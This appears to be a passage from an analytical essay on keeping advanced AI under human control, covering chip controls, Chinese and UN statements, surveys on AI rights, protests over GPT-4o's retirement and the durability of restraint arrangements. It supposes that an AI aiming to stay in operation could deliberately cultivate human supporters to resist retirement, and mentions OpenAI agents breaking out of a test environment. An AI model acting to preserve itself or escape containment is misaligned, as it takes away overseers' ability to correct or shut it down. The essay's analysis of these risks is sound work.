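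Chip controls could also backfire. If they left China far enough behind, it might have little to lose by letting a model loose, like the rulers who freed slaves when they were losing a war. This seems unlikely while Chinese models are only months behind, and Chinese officials don't talk as if they would welcome it. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

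A coalition of rivals has to start from a shared fear, as the wartime alliance against Germany did. Some of that fear has now been stated publicly in both capitals for the first time, although an essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, though he has no power to make them do so.

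States increasingly say they fear the same things, but the two largest are moving further apart in what they do about chips.

### Whether the public would side with AIs

A faction of ordinary people might try to free or help AIs because it thought the AIs deserved it, and surveys show some sympathy for them. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey questioned 3,500 American adults in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Of those asked in 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AIs. In an earlier survey of 1,061 American adults by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, about a third said that, in at least some cases, sentient AIs should have legal personhood or be able to sue. That was the lowest share for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included corporations and the environment.

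Someone can support rights for sentient AIs and still think that none exist, although one in five respondents in 2023 thought that some AIs were already sentient. The questions also don't settle which rights such AIs would have, and a ban on torturing an AI would threaten human control much less than a right to refuse shutdown.

Also in 2023, 69 percent supported banning sentient AI and 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans. Since the shares supporting rights for sentient AI (38 percent) and a ban on it (69 percent) add up to more than 100 percent, some people seem to want both. Presumably they would prefer that nobody made sentient AI, but would want it treated decently if somebody did. This view is coherent, but it could still split a coalition, because people who hold it would support strict control until they became convinced that an AI was sentient, and might then demand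 its release.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Utah's law also bars officials from recognising plants, land and the weather as persons, so it is unlikely to have been a response to a movement sympathetic to AI. Politicians may still find it useful to assert human authority over AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, told Axios in November that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A later legislature could repeal any of the state laws by an ordinary vote, so they are a better guide to present opinion than to opinion in 2070.

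People's actions are more informative than their answers to pollsters, and some people have already objected to a company switching an AI off. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. In San Francisco, about 200 people attended a mock funeral for one of Anthropic's retired models.

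Most of the protesters were customers who wanted a product back. They weren't asking OpenAI to give the model money, rights or freedom from correction, and OpenAI controlled it throughout. But a fairly unsophisticated chatbot had, apparently without trying, attracted enough supporters to delay its retirement by six months. An AI with the goal of staying in operation could cultivate such support deliberately.

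None of this gives much idea of how many people would side with AIs in a real conflict, when doing so might endanger them or lose them their neighbours' trust. The public leans towards restriction for now, though a small, devoted minority opposes it. The surveys are too few and too old to show whether that minority is growing.

### What a few young years can show

The oldest of the three state laws has been in force for less than a year, and even three years would provide almost no evidence that an arrangement of this kind is durable. An arrangement with a 5 percent annual risk of breaking has an 86 percent chance of lasting three years, and one with a 0.1 percent annual risk has a 99.7 percent chance. The safer arrangement is therefore only about 1.16 times as likely to last that long. This ratio would reach ten only after about 46 years.

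One early failure would be stronger evidence than decades without one, because the riskier arrangement is 50 times as likely as the safer one to fail in any given year. But it is hard to say what would count as a failure. OpenAI's board lost its fight in five days, but it wasn't trying to restrain an AI. The EU postponed the duties it had set before they applied, so nobody had yet broken them.

The calculation also assumes that later risk will resemble the risk in 2026. The 2026 risk may have been unusually low, because no AI can yet offer a general control of a country, and none of the restraints so far has required its members to give up much. We can't tell from a six-week delay what a company would do if waiting meant losing permanently to a rival. But these institutions are new, and people have reacted quickly to trouble. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, and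 by the end of November there had been three pauses, a White House accord and a declaration in Paris. If governments and companies can move closer together that fast when alarmed, the risk might fall as they gain experience, provided the accidents stay small enough to learn from.

Harder tests are coming. Anthropic has to decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training, with its rivals at most a few months away. New York will have to decide whether to fine a company that reports an incident late. When the first Illinois audits arrive in 2028, an auditor may have to tell the state that a model that thousands of businesses depend on is not safe to run.
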